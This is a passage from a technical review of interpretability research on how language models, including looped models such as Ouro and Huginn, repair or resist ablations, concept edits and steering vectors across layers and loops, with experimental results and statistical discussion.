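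An ordinary ablation cannot test this, because it compares only two conditions, with and without the component. The same two measurements could result from a backup component becoming active or an opposing component weakening. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the signal. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. They set these neurons to values on the line between their activity on a statement and on its partner.

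The position on this line is the dose, λ. At λ = 1 the core has its normal value, at λ = 0 it sits midway and carries no information about the verdict, and at λ = −1 it has the partner's value. At each dose they measured E, the amount by which a later component supports the correct verdict. Their proposed law is a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γ · λ

A neuron in Mistral-7B illustrates this. On true statements, both own and γ are about −0.40. The fitted line puts the neuron's contribution at −0.80 in the intact model, −0.40 when the core carries no signal and about zero when the signal is reversed. Removing the signal therefore raises the contribution by 0.40 logits. Someone who saw only that difference might conclude that the neuron compensates for the lost signal, but its remaining contribution of −0.40 still counts against the correct verdict.

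Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 with negative slopes counterweights and the 16 with positive slopes relays. They had selected components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for other components. Slopes tended to be larger in magnitude for components whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. Some of the coupling can therefore be seen in the weights before any intervention.

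Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in the three components where they checked for it. This does not contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30% figure, because swapping a neuron's value doesn't necessarily reduce the state's norm, whereas deleting a head usually does.

They also tested the ten later heads of the Mary-and-John circuit that their intervention could affect. Seven of the ten followed the law, all with negative slopes. These included five of the seven backup name movers tested. The steepest slope, −0.89, was for a head already known to suppress whichever name the earlier heads promote. The next steepest was −0.13.

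The evidence for a straight line is weaker than the evidence for a gradual response. Lines fitted at three doses predicted 65 to 91% of the variance at two doses in between, but Ahmad and colleagues found that a quadratic curve had about a sixth of the squared error at those doses. They accept that their test does not show the response is linear rather than some other shape. The test is evidence against a component that stays inactive until the signal falls below a threshold and then switches on.

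### Telling release from active correction

Even a perfect line with a negative slope would not rule out active correction, because a backup head that contributes nothing in the intact model and then helps in proportion to the signal lost would follow the same kind of line. The levels are more informative than the slope. Under pure release, a component's contribution starts below zero and ends at zero at best, whereas a component that ends above zero once the signal is gone is adding support of its own. Since E equals own at λ = 0, a negative own fits release. Own is negative for all four components that Ahmad and colleagues use as their main examples, but all four come from a single true-or-false task.

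Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided the repair of name copying in GPT-2 XL into its sources. They removed the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the correct name. Later components and rescaling then made up 0.97 logits:

| Source of the repair | Logits |
|---|---|
| Less suppression from heads known to suppress the name | 0.32 |
| Net change in all other heads and feed-forward layers | 0.51 |
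| Rescaling | about 0.14 |

Reduced opposition from the known suppressors therefore explains about a third. The second row is a net figure that may combine further reductions in opposition with new support, so it is not an upper bound on either.

Freezing the responding heads can show that the repair depends on those heads changing, but not whether they are dormant backups or counterweights. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers in GPT-2 small, held the responding heads at their outputs from the intact model, and saw the lead of the correct name drop sharply. The lead would also drop if the heads were counterweights, because a counterweight held at its intact output would go on opposing the correct name. Gong and colleagues' separate evidence for dormant backups is that these heads have little effect on the output until the name movers are removed.

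Negative contributions alone are weak evidence of opposition. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) examined tokens that a model did not choose and found thousands of components contributing negatively to them. The proportion of negative contributions was the same for competing tokens, to within 0.02. A component counts as opposing a specific signal only if its contribution changes with that signal, which the dose experiment measures.

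*Every Ablation Is a Dose* tests the signal only at or below its normal level, so a further test would be to raise it above that level. A component that always opposes the signal should push back harder as the signal grows, but a backup that responds only to a loss should not. The result would matter for steering, which usually adds a direction instead of removing one.

The amount of repair also depends on the model. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models after removals that each took away 0.5 logits directly. The 410-million-parameter model recovered about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost, while the 12-billion-parameter model recovered only about 0.12. The smaller model had much more standing suppression to release. Individual heads in the larger model still responded, and preventing this after a somewhat larger removal increased the damage by 0.30 logits. Repair dropped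 abruptly between these sizes. At a loss of roughly 0.8 logits, the 1.4-billion-parameter model repaired all of it and the 2.8-billion-parameter model about half. Ouro and Huginn fall in or near this range of sizes, so assuming any particular rate of repair for them would be risky.

### Repair of a damaged prompt

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, damaged the input instead of the inside of the model. They trained a small ten-layer transformer, with attention but no feed-forward layers, to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, using only clean sequences. They then corrupted between 10 and 90% of the positions in new sequences and studied the cases where the model still gave the right continuation, which they call context restoration.

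To locate the repair, they patched activations from the clean sequence into the corrupted one, one position at a time. At the first layer, patching a corrupted position changed the correct token's logit about 20 times as much as patching an uncorrupted one. By the fourth or fifth layer, patching uncorrupted positions had the larger effect, and patching corrupted ones had almost none. Near the final layer, the effect was concentrated at the last position, where the model makes its prediction. The same shift appeared in pretrained language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, at a depth that varied with the task.

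This could happen even if the early layers don't clean up the corrupted positions, because attention copies information to later positions, and the source no longer matters once they hold it. In either case, a correction has to target the positions that hold the information when it is applied. A patch at the damaged word works early, but later the rest of the model has stopped using that position.

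No particular head seems to perform the restoration. When Garg and Beck removed all eight heads of a layer in the small model, accuracy stayed close to normal on average across layers. In the pretrained models, they could often predict from the state after the first layer whether restoration by the later layers would fail. A linear probe on that state separated failures from successes with an average score of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

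### Recovery in the written text

A model can also recover after it has written something wrong. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models towards irrelevant topics during answers to practical questions, by adding a steering vector at one layer for every token of the answer. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was explaining how to calculate a probability while the vector pushed it towards human body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant explanation, although the steering was still on.

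McKenzie and colleagues call this endogenous steering resistance. They counted only answers in which the model openly started again and improved. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 3.8% of 4,877 steered answers, and the four smaller models in fewer than 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials. Open recovery was most common in the largest model, whereas net repair in the Pythia experiments decreased with model size, and the two probably have little in common.

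The off-topic text is evidently enough to trigger a restart, although a restart might suggest that the model has an internal signal that its state is off course. McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered answers and gave them to the same model with steering switched off, as if it had written them, a method called prefilling. The unsteered model restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model, and succeeded in about 95% of its restarts, compared with about 50%. Steering therefore makes restarts rarer and less successful.

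The text accounts for less of what happens after the model corrects itself. McKenzie and colleagues used a separate language model to score the relevance of the steered model's writing under three conditions in 447 episodes. The writing scored 8.7 with no helpful text before it, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the particular wording of the correction or from an internal mechanism. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction reduced the number of restarts by 25%, which is some evidence for an internal contribution.

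A looped model can also recover this way, but only after it has generated some text. Coconut and CODI produce no new text during their latent steps, so any correction at that stage has to come from the hidden states.

### Early and late interventions

The accounts agree that a change near the end of the network leaves few components to respond to it, but they differ on what happens to an early change.

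| Account | Early change | Late change |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | offset only if it shortens the final state | the same |
| Standing opposition | meets most of the counterweights that read it | meets few or none |
| Iterative inference | many layers can correct it, if the original evidence survives | little correction |
| Context restoration | effective at the damaged words | effective at the position making the prediction |
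| Recovery in text | an error early in the answer leaves room to restart | an error near its end leaves little room |

A late change does not have more effect overall just because it triggers fewer responses from later layers. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating an early layer had almost no direct effect but a large total effect, because much of the later computation relied on that layer. The standard measure of repair does not capture this effect because it compares the damage with the direct effect. An early intervention can therefore fade along its original direction and still change the answer through what later layers have already computed from it.

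The same distinction complicates a result from *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), which tracked vectors injected into the residual stream. The injected direction decayed exponentially over the following layers as the state moved back towards normal. The paper gives this decay as part of the reason late-layer injections fail to influence the output. But decay alone would weaken early injections more, because they pass through more layers. Late injections more plausibly fail because too few layers remain to turn them into a different answer, which the paper also mentions.

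In an ordinary 48-layer transformer, only the final normalisation can respond to a change made after layer 48. In Ouro-2.6B, the same change at the end of loop 1 is followed by 144 more layer applications. These rerun the layers that produced the original content, which can compute it again from whatever evidence remains in the state. If the iterative inference account is right, a single edit there is exposed to far more correction than its place at the end of the stack would suggest, and a sustained intervention has a better chance of lasting. The standing-opposition account gives less reason to expect repetition to help, because each new application of the edit would meet the same counterweights.

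## Edits and ablations at different loops

To test whether Ouro's later loops undo an early change, Wang and Reid replaced or removed concepts at single loops and at several loops in a row, then checked the answer. For each concept, they needed a direction in the hidden state that was valid at the loop they were editing.

### A Jacobian lens for each loop

In the Jacobian lens, the average derivative J links an earlier state (the source) to a later one (the target). If u is the vector that the output head uses to score a token, the lens gives that token the score

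u · (J h) = (Jᵀu) · h

The right side shows that this score is also the dot product of the state h and the direction Jᵀu. Pushing h along Jᵀu therefore raises the token's score more than an equal push in any other direction. The token's lens direction is Jᵀu scaled to length one, and researchers can use it for both reading and editing.

Wang and Reid first built the lens using the state at the end of loop 4 as the target for every source. This lens decoded punctuation throughout loops 1 to 3, because the average derivative is nearly zero over that distance. When they instead used the end of each loop as the target for the layers inside it, the lens decoded meaningful words. On the riddle about the currency of the boot-shaped country, the middle layers of loop 1 decoded to words such as "boots" and "footwear", and those of loop 2 decoded to "Italy".

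Wang and Reid also tested whether an average linear map could carry the concept of Italy from the middle of loop 2 to the middle of loop 3, since both states contain it. The mapped state had only about a tenth of the Italy component found in the real loop-3 state. By contrast, a map across 39 layers of Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary 64-layer transformer, preserved the concept. Information about Italy must still cross Ouro's loop boundary in some form, because the later loops have only the state to work from. Wang and Reid attribute the loss to Ouro's training, which makes each loop end in a state that the output head can decode into the next word. The next loop has to turn that state back into concepts, and an edit made in loop 2 has to survive this conversion.

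### Swapping one concept for another

Each trial used a prompt whose answer depends on a country, a month, an animal or a number. Wang and Reid moved the state's component along that concept's direction to the direction of another concept in the same category. They did this at every token position and throughout the middle layers of the chosen loops. A trial succeeded if the model gave the answer that follows from the new concept. Without edits, Ouro-2.6B answered 42 of 64 prompts correctly, so some swaps probably failed because the model didn't know the new answer.

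They repeated the experiment on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the same model after further training on about 8.3 million examples of maths, code, science and chat. The countries, months and animals columns show successes out of 48 in the original model.

| Loops edited | Successes in 192 trials | 95% interval | Countries | Months | Animals | Ouro-2.6B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 only | 40 (21%) | 15–27% | 31 | 0 | 9 | 17% |
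| 3 only | 56 (29%) | 23–36% | about 30 | – | – | 28% |
| 4 only | 48 (25%) | 19–31% | 30 | 12 | 6 | 26% |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 73 (38%) | 31–45% | 33 | 16 | 24 | 35% |
| 2, 3 and 4, double strength | 14 (7%) | 4–11% | 10 | 0 | 4 | 5% |

The usual interval for the difference between two success rates is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 · √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / 192]

By this formula, the sustained edit beats an edit at loop 2 alone by 17 percentage points (interval 8 to 26) and an edit at loop 4 alone by 13 points (4 to 22). It beats an edit at loop 3 alone by 9 points, but the interval is −1 to 18, so this difference could be due to chance. The differences between single-loop edits are even less certain. Loop 3 beats loop 2 by 8 points (−0.3 to 17) and loop 4 by 4 points (−5 to 13), and loop 4 beats loop 2 by 4 points (−4 to 13).

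These intervals are rough because they treat all trials as independent. All conditions use the same trials, so a paired comparison might be more precise. But the 192 trials probably use each of the 64 prompts three times, which would give less information than 192 separate prompts.

The fine-tuned model shows the same order, with a larger gap of 11 points between loops 2 and 3 (about 3 to 19). Loop 2 may well be the worst place for a single edit, but testing a fine-tuned copy in the same way is not an independent replication. The order of the three loops is not established, and there is little evidence on whether loop 3 is better than loop 4.

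Results also differed greatly between categories, which the totals don't show. Timing hardly mattered for countries, where 31 swaps succeeded at loop 2, 30 at loop 4 and 33 with the sustained edit. Nearly all of the sustained edit's advantage comes from months and animals, while the numbers category never changed in any condition.

Overlap between directions may explain part of this. If a swap moves a component of size c to a new direction whose cosine with the original is r, a component of size c·r remains along the original direction. The average cosine is 0.67 for months and 0.36 for countries, so a swap leaves about two thirds of the original component for months and about a third for countries. However, the sustained edit still helped greatly for animals, whose average cosine of 0.39 is close to that of countries.

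Doubling the strength of an edit applied at all three loops cut its success rate from 38% to 7%, so a stronger edit does not make up for poor timing, at least in that case. Wang and Reid do not report this test for an edit at a single loop. They also did not edit loop 1, so "early" in these results means the second of four loops.

### Two ways an edit can fail

To find out why single-loop edits fail, Wang and Reid applied the output head at the end of every loop and ranked the original and new answers. Without an edit, the original answer's median rank was between 1 and 3 after loop 1, depending on the category, and 1 in every category after loop 2.

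When an edit at loop 2 failed, the new answer typically reached rank 7 at the end of that loop. By the end of loop 4 it had fallen to rank 44 and the original answer was back in first place. Wang and Reid conclude that the later loops recompute the original content and overwrite the edit. The edit changed the state along only one concept's direction, so the rest of the state still held information about the prompt. This differs from the Hydra effect, in which a different layer compensates for an ablated one, because Ouro runs the same layers again.

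Loop 4 is the last, so no later loop can undo an edit made there. When such an edit failed, the original answer was already at rank 1 as the loop began, and the new answer typically rose only to rank 11. Wang and Reid interpret this as the edit failing to displace an answer that had already settled. On their account, both problems partly affect an edit at loop 3, because the remaining loop can re-derive the original answer, and that answer is already somewhat settled, though less than at loop 4. When the sustained edit succeeded, the original answer fell to a median rank of 294.

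The evidence for re-derivation is stronger than the evidence for settling. The new answer fell from rank 7 to rank 44 during two unedited loops, as re-derivation predicts. But early and late edits initially raised the new answer to similar ranks, 7 and 11, and the original answer was already at or near the top before loop 2 began. If the original answer was harder to displace at loop 4, it must have had a larger lead over the other tokens, which ranks do not show. Alternatively, the model may need more than the rest of one loop to work out what follows from the new concept.

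Re-derivation is compatible with the noise experiment of Olszowiec and colleagues, in which the disturbance grew from loop to loop in Ouro. They measured the total distance between the noisy and clean states, which can grow even as an edit loses its effect on the answer. Their noise also damaged the prompt information that later loops would need to re-derive anything.

### Removing one direction or ten

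For the ablations, Wang and Reid took the 42 prompts that Ouro had answered correctly, removed the concept each answer depended on, and counted how many answers stayed correct.

| What they removed | Loop 2 only | Loop 4 only | Loops 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept's direction | 42 of 42 | 32 of 42 | 30 of 42 |
| Ten leading directions of each state | 6 of 42 | 0 of 42 | 0 of 42 |

Removing the direction of an unrelated word from all three loops changed no answers, so the losses in the first row are specific to the concept.

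Removing a single direction changed ten answers at loop 4 and none at loop 2. If the loop made no difference, all ten changes would occur at the same loop only about once in 500 tries. Removing the direction from loops 2 and 3 as well as loop 4 changed only two more answers. Ablating at the last loop is therefore almost as effective as ablating at all three, whereas a swap works noticeably better when sustained across loops. A likely reason is that an ablation only has to stop the last loop from using the concept, while a swap also has to make a new answer the top one.

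The ten-direction ablation began with a search for the lens directions that together best reconstructed each state in an unedited run. Wang and Reid repeated the search at every layer and position, then removed the ten directions found there:

h ← h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the ten directions. Removing these directions at loop 2 left 6 of 42 answers correct, with an interval of roughly 7 to 28%. Removing ten directions for random words left 37 of 42 correct, even when they were removed at all three loops.

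Wang and Reid conclude that later loops can restore a single deleted direction but not the wider set of concepts in the state, so repair depends on how many directions are removed. But the two ablations also differ in what they remove. The wider one removes whatever each state represents most strongly, which probably includes words from the prompt and the emerging answer. If later loops re-derive a concept from the remaining evidence, removing that evidence should prevent repair, however many directions it occupies. The random control matches the number of directions but not how much of the state they account for. Ablations of intermediate width, such as three or five directions, would show whether repair fails gradually.

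The fine-tuned model gave nearly the same results at loop 2, where 37 of 38 answers survived removing one direction and 4 survived removing ten. Ablating a single direction at an early loop is therefore a risky way to test whether a looped model uses a concept.

### Huginn's last window

Each Huginn lens is reliable only for the one or two iterations before its target. For the interventions, Wang and Reid used lenses with targets at iterations 4, 8, 12 and 16, and edited the last three of the resulting windows. They ran the ablations on the 28 prompts that Huginn had answered correctly.

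| Measure | Second-to-last window | Last window | All three windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful swaps | 5 of 192 | 25 of 192 | 25 of 192 |
| Answers kept after removing one direction | 28 of 28 | 17 of 28 | 17 of 28 |
| Answers kept after removing ten directions | 27 of 28 | 0 of 28 | 1 of 28 |

Editing only the last window worked as well as editing all three, and both produced the same number of successful swaps in every category. Sustaining the edit added nothing, unlike in Ouro.

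Wang and Reid attribute this to the short reach of the lens, meaning that a direction found for one target is no longer right a few iterations later. Their measurements suggest that this explanation is incomplete. The lenses for iterations 8 and 12 are almost identical at matching points, with a cosine of 0.9991, so a concept's direction apparently changes very little from one iteration to the next. An edit just before iteration 12 was therefore probably correct when they made it, but its effect became unpredictable over the next four iterations. Re-reading the prompt is a plausible cause, given how quickly a replacement prompt took over in Huginn. Copying the whole state from another prompt at iteration 12 would test this without relying on a lens.

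Huginn's weak performance on the task explains some of its low success rate. Without an edit, it answered only 28 of 64 prompts correctly, against Ouro's 42. A gap remains relative to these baselines, with a best swap rate of 30% for Huginn and 58% for Ouro. The baseline cannot explain the difference between Huginn's windows, because it is the same for both. The ablations also used only prompts that Huginn could answer, and ablating in the last window changed 11 answers, while ablating in the one before changed none.

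Late edits worked well when the model had little left to compute. When Wang and Reid swapped a word that Huginn was about to output, the new word was among the top five candidates in 124 of 126 trials. Swapping a concept that the answer depends on is harder, perhaps because an early edit fades and a late one leaves the model too few iterations to work out the new answer.

### Early changes that last

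Running the same layers again does not always undo an early edit. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) describes experiments on a model that follows a chain of ten relations from a starting entity, using six loops of a four-layer block. The researchers located the furthest entity the model had reached and replaced its representation with one from a chain with a different start but the same remaining relations. When they did this at loops 1 to 5, the model's output after all six loops was the new chain's endpoint in 79 to 99% of cases.

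After replacements at loops 1 to 4, the model predicted the new endpoint in at most 0.4% of cases before loop 5, but in 77 to 98% at loop 5. Checking the model's answer one loop after an edit at loop 1 would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that the edit had failed. In a control, replacing the entity's representation with one of the same entity reached by a different route preserved the original answer more than 99% of the time.

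One likely reason for the contrast with Ouro is that each step of the chain needs only the current entity and the next relation, so once the entity changes, later loops continue from the new one. The replacement also covered a whole subspace that represents entities, whereas the Ouro swaps changed one direction.

In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) studied the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which keeps two states and re-reads the puzzle throughout its computation. They set the high-level state, which produces the answer, to zero at one of 16 steps in 1,000 Sudoku puzzles. Doing this at the first step lowered the share of correct cells, normally 81.8%, by 6.8 points, compared with 26.0 points at the last step. The later steps therefore repaired most of the early damage, but some of it persisted.

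The results were very different when Rodrigues and Kang replaced the high-level state with the state from another puzzle. Accuracy fell by 60.6 points when they replaced it at step 4, counting from zero, and by 66.7 points at the final step. Eleven steps with the original puzzle as input were not enough for the network to recover, and its output even overwrote some of the digits given in the puzzle. The network can evidently start again from a blank state but can get stuck on a complete, wrong solution. Recovery therefore depends on the strength of the competing content as well as the number of steps left.

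### Repair that training teaches

Ouro's re-derivation is probably a by-product of training every loop to predict the next token, since nobody trained it to undo edits. In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead trained a looped model to correct errors in its own state. The model solves systems of equations modulo 23, such as x₇ = 20, x₄₂ = 2 and x₂₃ = x₇ + x₄₂. Each iteration computes the variables that depend only on values already found.

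Between iterations, Altabaa and colleagues' model converts its state into discrete symbols, with separate slots for variable names, operations and values, and then back into vectors. During training, the researchers occasionally replaced some values with random ones. The training objective still required the right values, so the model had to learn to find and correct the wrong ones. A repeated block of two layers did not benefit significantly from this training. With four layers, the model solved nearly all problems with up to 128 variables, although it had trained on at most 32. The researchers suggest the extra layers are necessary because each iteration has to correct earlier errors before doing its own step.

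This result measures accuracy on whole problems, not how often the model repairs an error planted at a particular iteration. The best model with error correction was also wider than the best one without it, which may account for some of the gain. Repair was possible because the random replacements changed only the values and left intact the equations needed to recompute them. A researcher who changed a value in such a model would be introducing the kind of error it had learned to correct. To have a lasting effect, the researcher would probably have to repeat the edit at every iteration or change the equation itself.

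Another form of trained correction adds a separate component between loops. *Rectifying Latent Dynamics inside Looped Transformers* (2026) addresses models in which extra loops turn correct predictions into wrong ones. A small three-layer network R adjusts each loop's update Δ before the model adds it to the state:

H(t) = H(t−1) + η(t) ⊙ [Δ(t) + R(Δ(t))]

The vector η scales each coordinate of the update. Training this network worked slightly better than fine-tuning all the layers with a standard lightweight method and required far fewer trainable parameters. R receives only the update, not the state, so an edit to the state between loops would reach R only through its effect on the next update. This kind of correction therefore need not oppose edits the way the training used by Altabaa and colleagues probably would.

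### Changing the order of the layers

The edits and ablations above change the state but leave intact the layers that could repair it. In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) changed the computation by swapping layers in the middle of the network. They compared models with the same total depth of 24 layer applications. One repeated a four-layer block six times. Another repeated a four-layer block four times, with four unrepeated layers before it and four after.

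Swapping even a single layer hurt performance much more in the fully looped model than in an ordinary transformer, both at predicting the last word of a passage and at tracking variables' values. The model with separate first and last layers was about as robust as the ordinary transformer. So a looped model can be sensitive to changes in its layers, even though Ouro's later loops readily undo a narrow change to its state.

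Kapl and colleagues attribute the improvement to the separate first and last layers. But that model also had 12 distinct layers, while the fully looped one had four, so the extra parameters may have helped. Ouro is also fully looped, but its block has 48 distinct layers, so a swap may harm it less than it would harm a model that repeats only four.

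## Steering vectors and learned controllers across loops

Unlike an edit, a steering vector adds the same push whatever the state already contains. To compute one, researchers collect texts that show a behaviour and texts that do not, record the hidden state at the same place for each, and subtract one average from the other:

d = mean(h, behaviour present) − mean(h, behaviour absent)

In a looped model, the place where a steering vector is extracted or added is defined by both the layer and the loop. Layer 24 of Ouro-2.6B produces a set of states in each of four loops, so it could yield four different vectors. Researchers could add any of these vectors at one or more of the four loops.

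### One vector or one per loop

A single vector can work in every loop only if the model responds to it similarly each time. Ouro does so over short distances. Wang and Reid computed average Jacobians from layers to the end of their own loop, then compared them across loops. The mean cosine similarity was 0.885 for matching layers and 0.555 for random pairs, so a direction that makes "Italy" more likely at the end of loop 2 should do much the same in loop 3. But for Jacobians to the final output, the same layer in two different loops was no more similar (0.676) than the average pair of layers (0.711), so a reused vector's effect on the answer probably depends on which loop it is added in.

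The vectors themselves can also differ between loops. Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, found that in three Ouro models the refusal direction computed after loop 1 had a cosine of only 0.41 to 0.84 with the one from the last loop. One vector might still work across loops despite a low cosine. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt in Llama 2 7B Chat, an ordinary transformer, and found that they pointed in distinctly different directions but steered about equally well.

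Braun also found two measurements that predict whether a vector will work reliably: how closely the differences between individual pairs of examples agree in direction, and how well the vector separates the two sets of states. A researcher could calculate both for each loop before steering.

### Single and sustained pushes

A fair comparison of a single push with a sustained one holds the total strength equal. Suppose that a push of size α at iteration k changes the result by α·g(k), and that the pushes are small enough for their effects to add up. Spreading the same total over K iterations then gives

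effect = (α/K) · [g(1) + g(2) + ... + g(K)]

A sustained push of total strength α, split evenly across iterations, moves the result by α times the average gain. It can never move the result more than a single push of the same total strength at the best iteration, or less than one at the worst. In the toy loop that halves every change, four pushes of 0.25 move the result by 0.23, compared with 0.06 for a single early push of 1 and 0.5 for a late one.

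Larger pushes don't necessarily add up in this way. In the tanh loop, a single push of −0.2 reverses the outcome only if it comes early, but four pushes of −0.05, one before each of the first four iterations, also reverse it. A sustained schedule is therefore useful when the best iteration is unknown. It also keeps each push small, which helps because strong steering can degrade a model's text.

In Wang and Reid's concept swaps, the sustained condition applied the full edit in three loops, which is three times as much intervention as a single-loop swap. That difference may account for some of its advantage, so the swaps do not settle the question for Ouro.

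*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) offers a partial analogy, with written tokens in place of iterations. The researchers steered OLMo 3 7B, an ordinary transformer, for different numbers of tokens, starting at the last token of the prompt. For each duration, they chose the strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the model's score on a general test. Steering briefly at the start kept most of the control that steering throughout gave, and it reduced capability less. In one example, steering only the last prompt token made the model write "Sorry", and it then completed the refusal without further steering. That word stays in the context and influences everything written after it. Iterations on a single token add no text to the context, so the effect of an early push in Ouro or Huginn has to persist in the hidden state.

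A good test would also separate the effect of well-timed steering from the effect of steering less often. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) describes a suitable control for diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over many steps. The control applies steering at constant strength only within a chosen window of steps. Comparing it with a schedule whose strength varies from step to step shows whether the variation helps.

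### A learned map that selects the next move

In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) replaced the fixed vector with a learned map. Their main task is a walk on a graph of ten nodes, where each node has one arrow going out and one coming in. The prompt lists the arrows and a starting node s, and the model must give the node eight steps later. If f(v) is the node after v, the answer is f⁸(s).

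The model runs a two-layer block F six times. Training scored only the final answer, so the model did not have to take one step per loop. When Wu and colleagues decoded the state after each loop, they found that the predicted node often moved two steps in some loops and one in others.

They then froze the model and placed a map J in front of the next loop:

h(t+1) = F(J(h(t))), where J(h) = h(D + AB) + b

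D scales each coordinate separately, AB is a low-rank matrix that mixes coordinates, and b is a constant vector. If D left every coordinate unchanged and AB were zero, J would just add b, and b would be a steering vector. In general J is more flexible, because the change it makes depends on the current state. But J acts on each token separately, so it cannot look up an arrow elsewhere in the prompt, and the frozen block still has to do that.

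After six loops, the model has its answer u. Wu and colleagues trained one map to make a seventh loop move to the next node, f(u), and another to make it move two nodes on. On graphs absent from the training data of both the model and the maps, the unsteered seventh loop moved one step in 48.2% of cases. The one-hop map raised this to 99.6%, and the two-hop map produced a two-step move in 98.2% of cases. The same weights and starting state could therefore produce either move, depending on the map. The one-hop map mostly made an existing tendency reliable, since the model already took that step about half the time.

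The maps became less accurate with repeated use. Applying the one-hop map before two successive loops reached the right node in 93.6% of cases, but by the third use accuracy had fallen to 56.3%, compared with 23.6% for the two-hop map. By the eighth use, sequences that mixed the maps were right about 10% of the time, no better than guessing among ten nodes. Accuracy also depended on order. A one-hop move followed by a two-hop move succeeded in 65.3% of cases, and the reverse order in 74.5%, although both should end three steps ahead.

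Even the success at the second use depended on the model. In four other models with the same design, two consecutive one-hop moves succeeded in only 18 to 83% of cases.

Accuracy probably declines because Wu and colleagues trained each map only on states after loop 6, while by its third use a map receives a state that two steered loops have already changed. In a separate set of models, they trained maps for repeated use over 16 loops. Accuracy was 97.4% at loops 9 to 16 but 35.1% at loops 17 to 32, so this training extended the range of control without removing the limit.

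They also tested what happens when the map stops. The table shows accuracy on sequences that mix one-hop and two-hop moves.

| Use of the map | After 2 added loops | After 4 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every added loop | 78.9% | 12.6% | 10.1% |
| Before the first only | 32.9% | 7.5% | 15.0% |
| Never | 2.9% | 10.5% | 16.2% |

Sustained use of the map was clearly better at two loops but had no advantage at eight. By eight loops the unsteered model had gained accuracy, partly because long walks sometimes return to u, the answer it already had. The comparison also differs from sustained steering towards a fixed goal because each added loop had a new target. Stopping the map therefore removed the instruction for the next move as well as the steering.

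In another experiment, Wu and colleagues turned Qwen3-8B into a looped model by repeating all its layers, and trained it with only four loops on tasks such as doubling a number several times. They then tested it on requests that needed five to eight steps. After four steered loops, the model got 25.6% correct if it stopped, 28.6% if it ran four more loops without J, and 89.7% if it ran four more with J.

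### How attention carries the selection

To find out how J changes the next move, Wu and colleagues separated two parts of attention. A head's output is

z = P · V

The pattern P determines how much the head reads from each position, and the values V are the content it reads there. Copying P from one run into another makes the head weight positions as it did in the first run but read the second run's content.

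They first checked that this works as intended. Suppose run 1 has reached node C, and its graph contains the arrow C→D. Run 2 has reached A and should move to B, and its graph also contains C→E. Copying only the head's pattern from run 1 into run 2 should make run 2 answer E, because the head now reads the record for C in run 2's own graph. Copying the head's whole output should make run 2 answer D. The small graph models answered E in 77.8% of the pattern tests and D in 80.9% of the output tests.

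Next, Wu and colleagues copied patterns between steered and unsteered runs on the same graph. On average across three models, steered patterns raised one-hop accuracy in unsteered runs from 39.2% to 61.6%, and unsteered patterns lowered it in steered runs from 99.7% to 68.1%. In these models, the patterns therefore carry part of the effect of J, but the rest of the state also matters. Patterns from two-hop runs made 65.9% of one-hop runs take two steps, and copying patterns in the other direction changed the move in 78.5% of two-hop runs. The three models were chosen because their decoded answers showed both kinds of move, so the averages may not hold for graph models in general.

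For Ouro-2.6B, they wrote the walk as ten sentences, such as "Alice passes the letter to Bob", that together define a cycle. The question asks who has the letter after a given number of steps. They fine-tuned Ouro on questions with one to four steps, froze it, and then trained a map on questions with one to eight. They applied the same map before loops 2, 3 and 4. All the tests below used eight-step questions.

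| Intervention | Correct answers out of 256 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Map before loops 2, 3 and 4 | 251 |
| Steered patterns copied into 16 heads at loop 4 | 248 |
| Steered values copied instead of patterns | 0 |
| Patterns from loop 2 copied into loop 4 | 0 |
| Patterns from an unrelated graph | 0 |
| Steered patterns copied into 16 other heads | 0 |

The patterns from the wrong loop failed completely, so these heads need to read something different at loop 4 from what they read at loop 2. The mechanism therefore depends on the loop, but the experiments did not systematically compare early with late steering. Wu and colleagues trained the map for three loops together, did not test it at one loop alone, and copied patterns only into loop 4.

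The 248 correct answers also don't show that steering at loop 4 is enough. The copied patterns came from a run that the map had steered since loop 2, so they probably already reflected where the walk had led.

The moves a map can select also depend on how the model was trained. Wu and colleagues trained five pairs of graph models from identical starting weights. One model in each pair learned only from its final answer, while the other also learned to predict the next node of the walk after every loop. With maps, the models that also learned from every loop made a one-hop move in 100% of cases but a two-hop move in only 13.2%, compared with 66.5% and 50.5% for the models trained only on the final answer.

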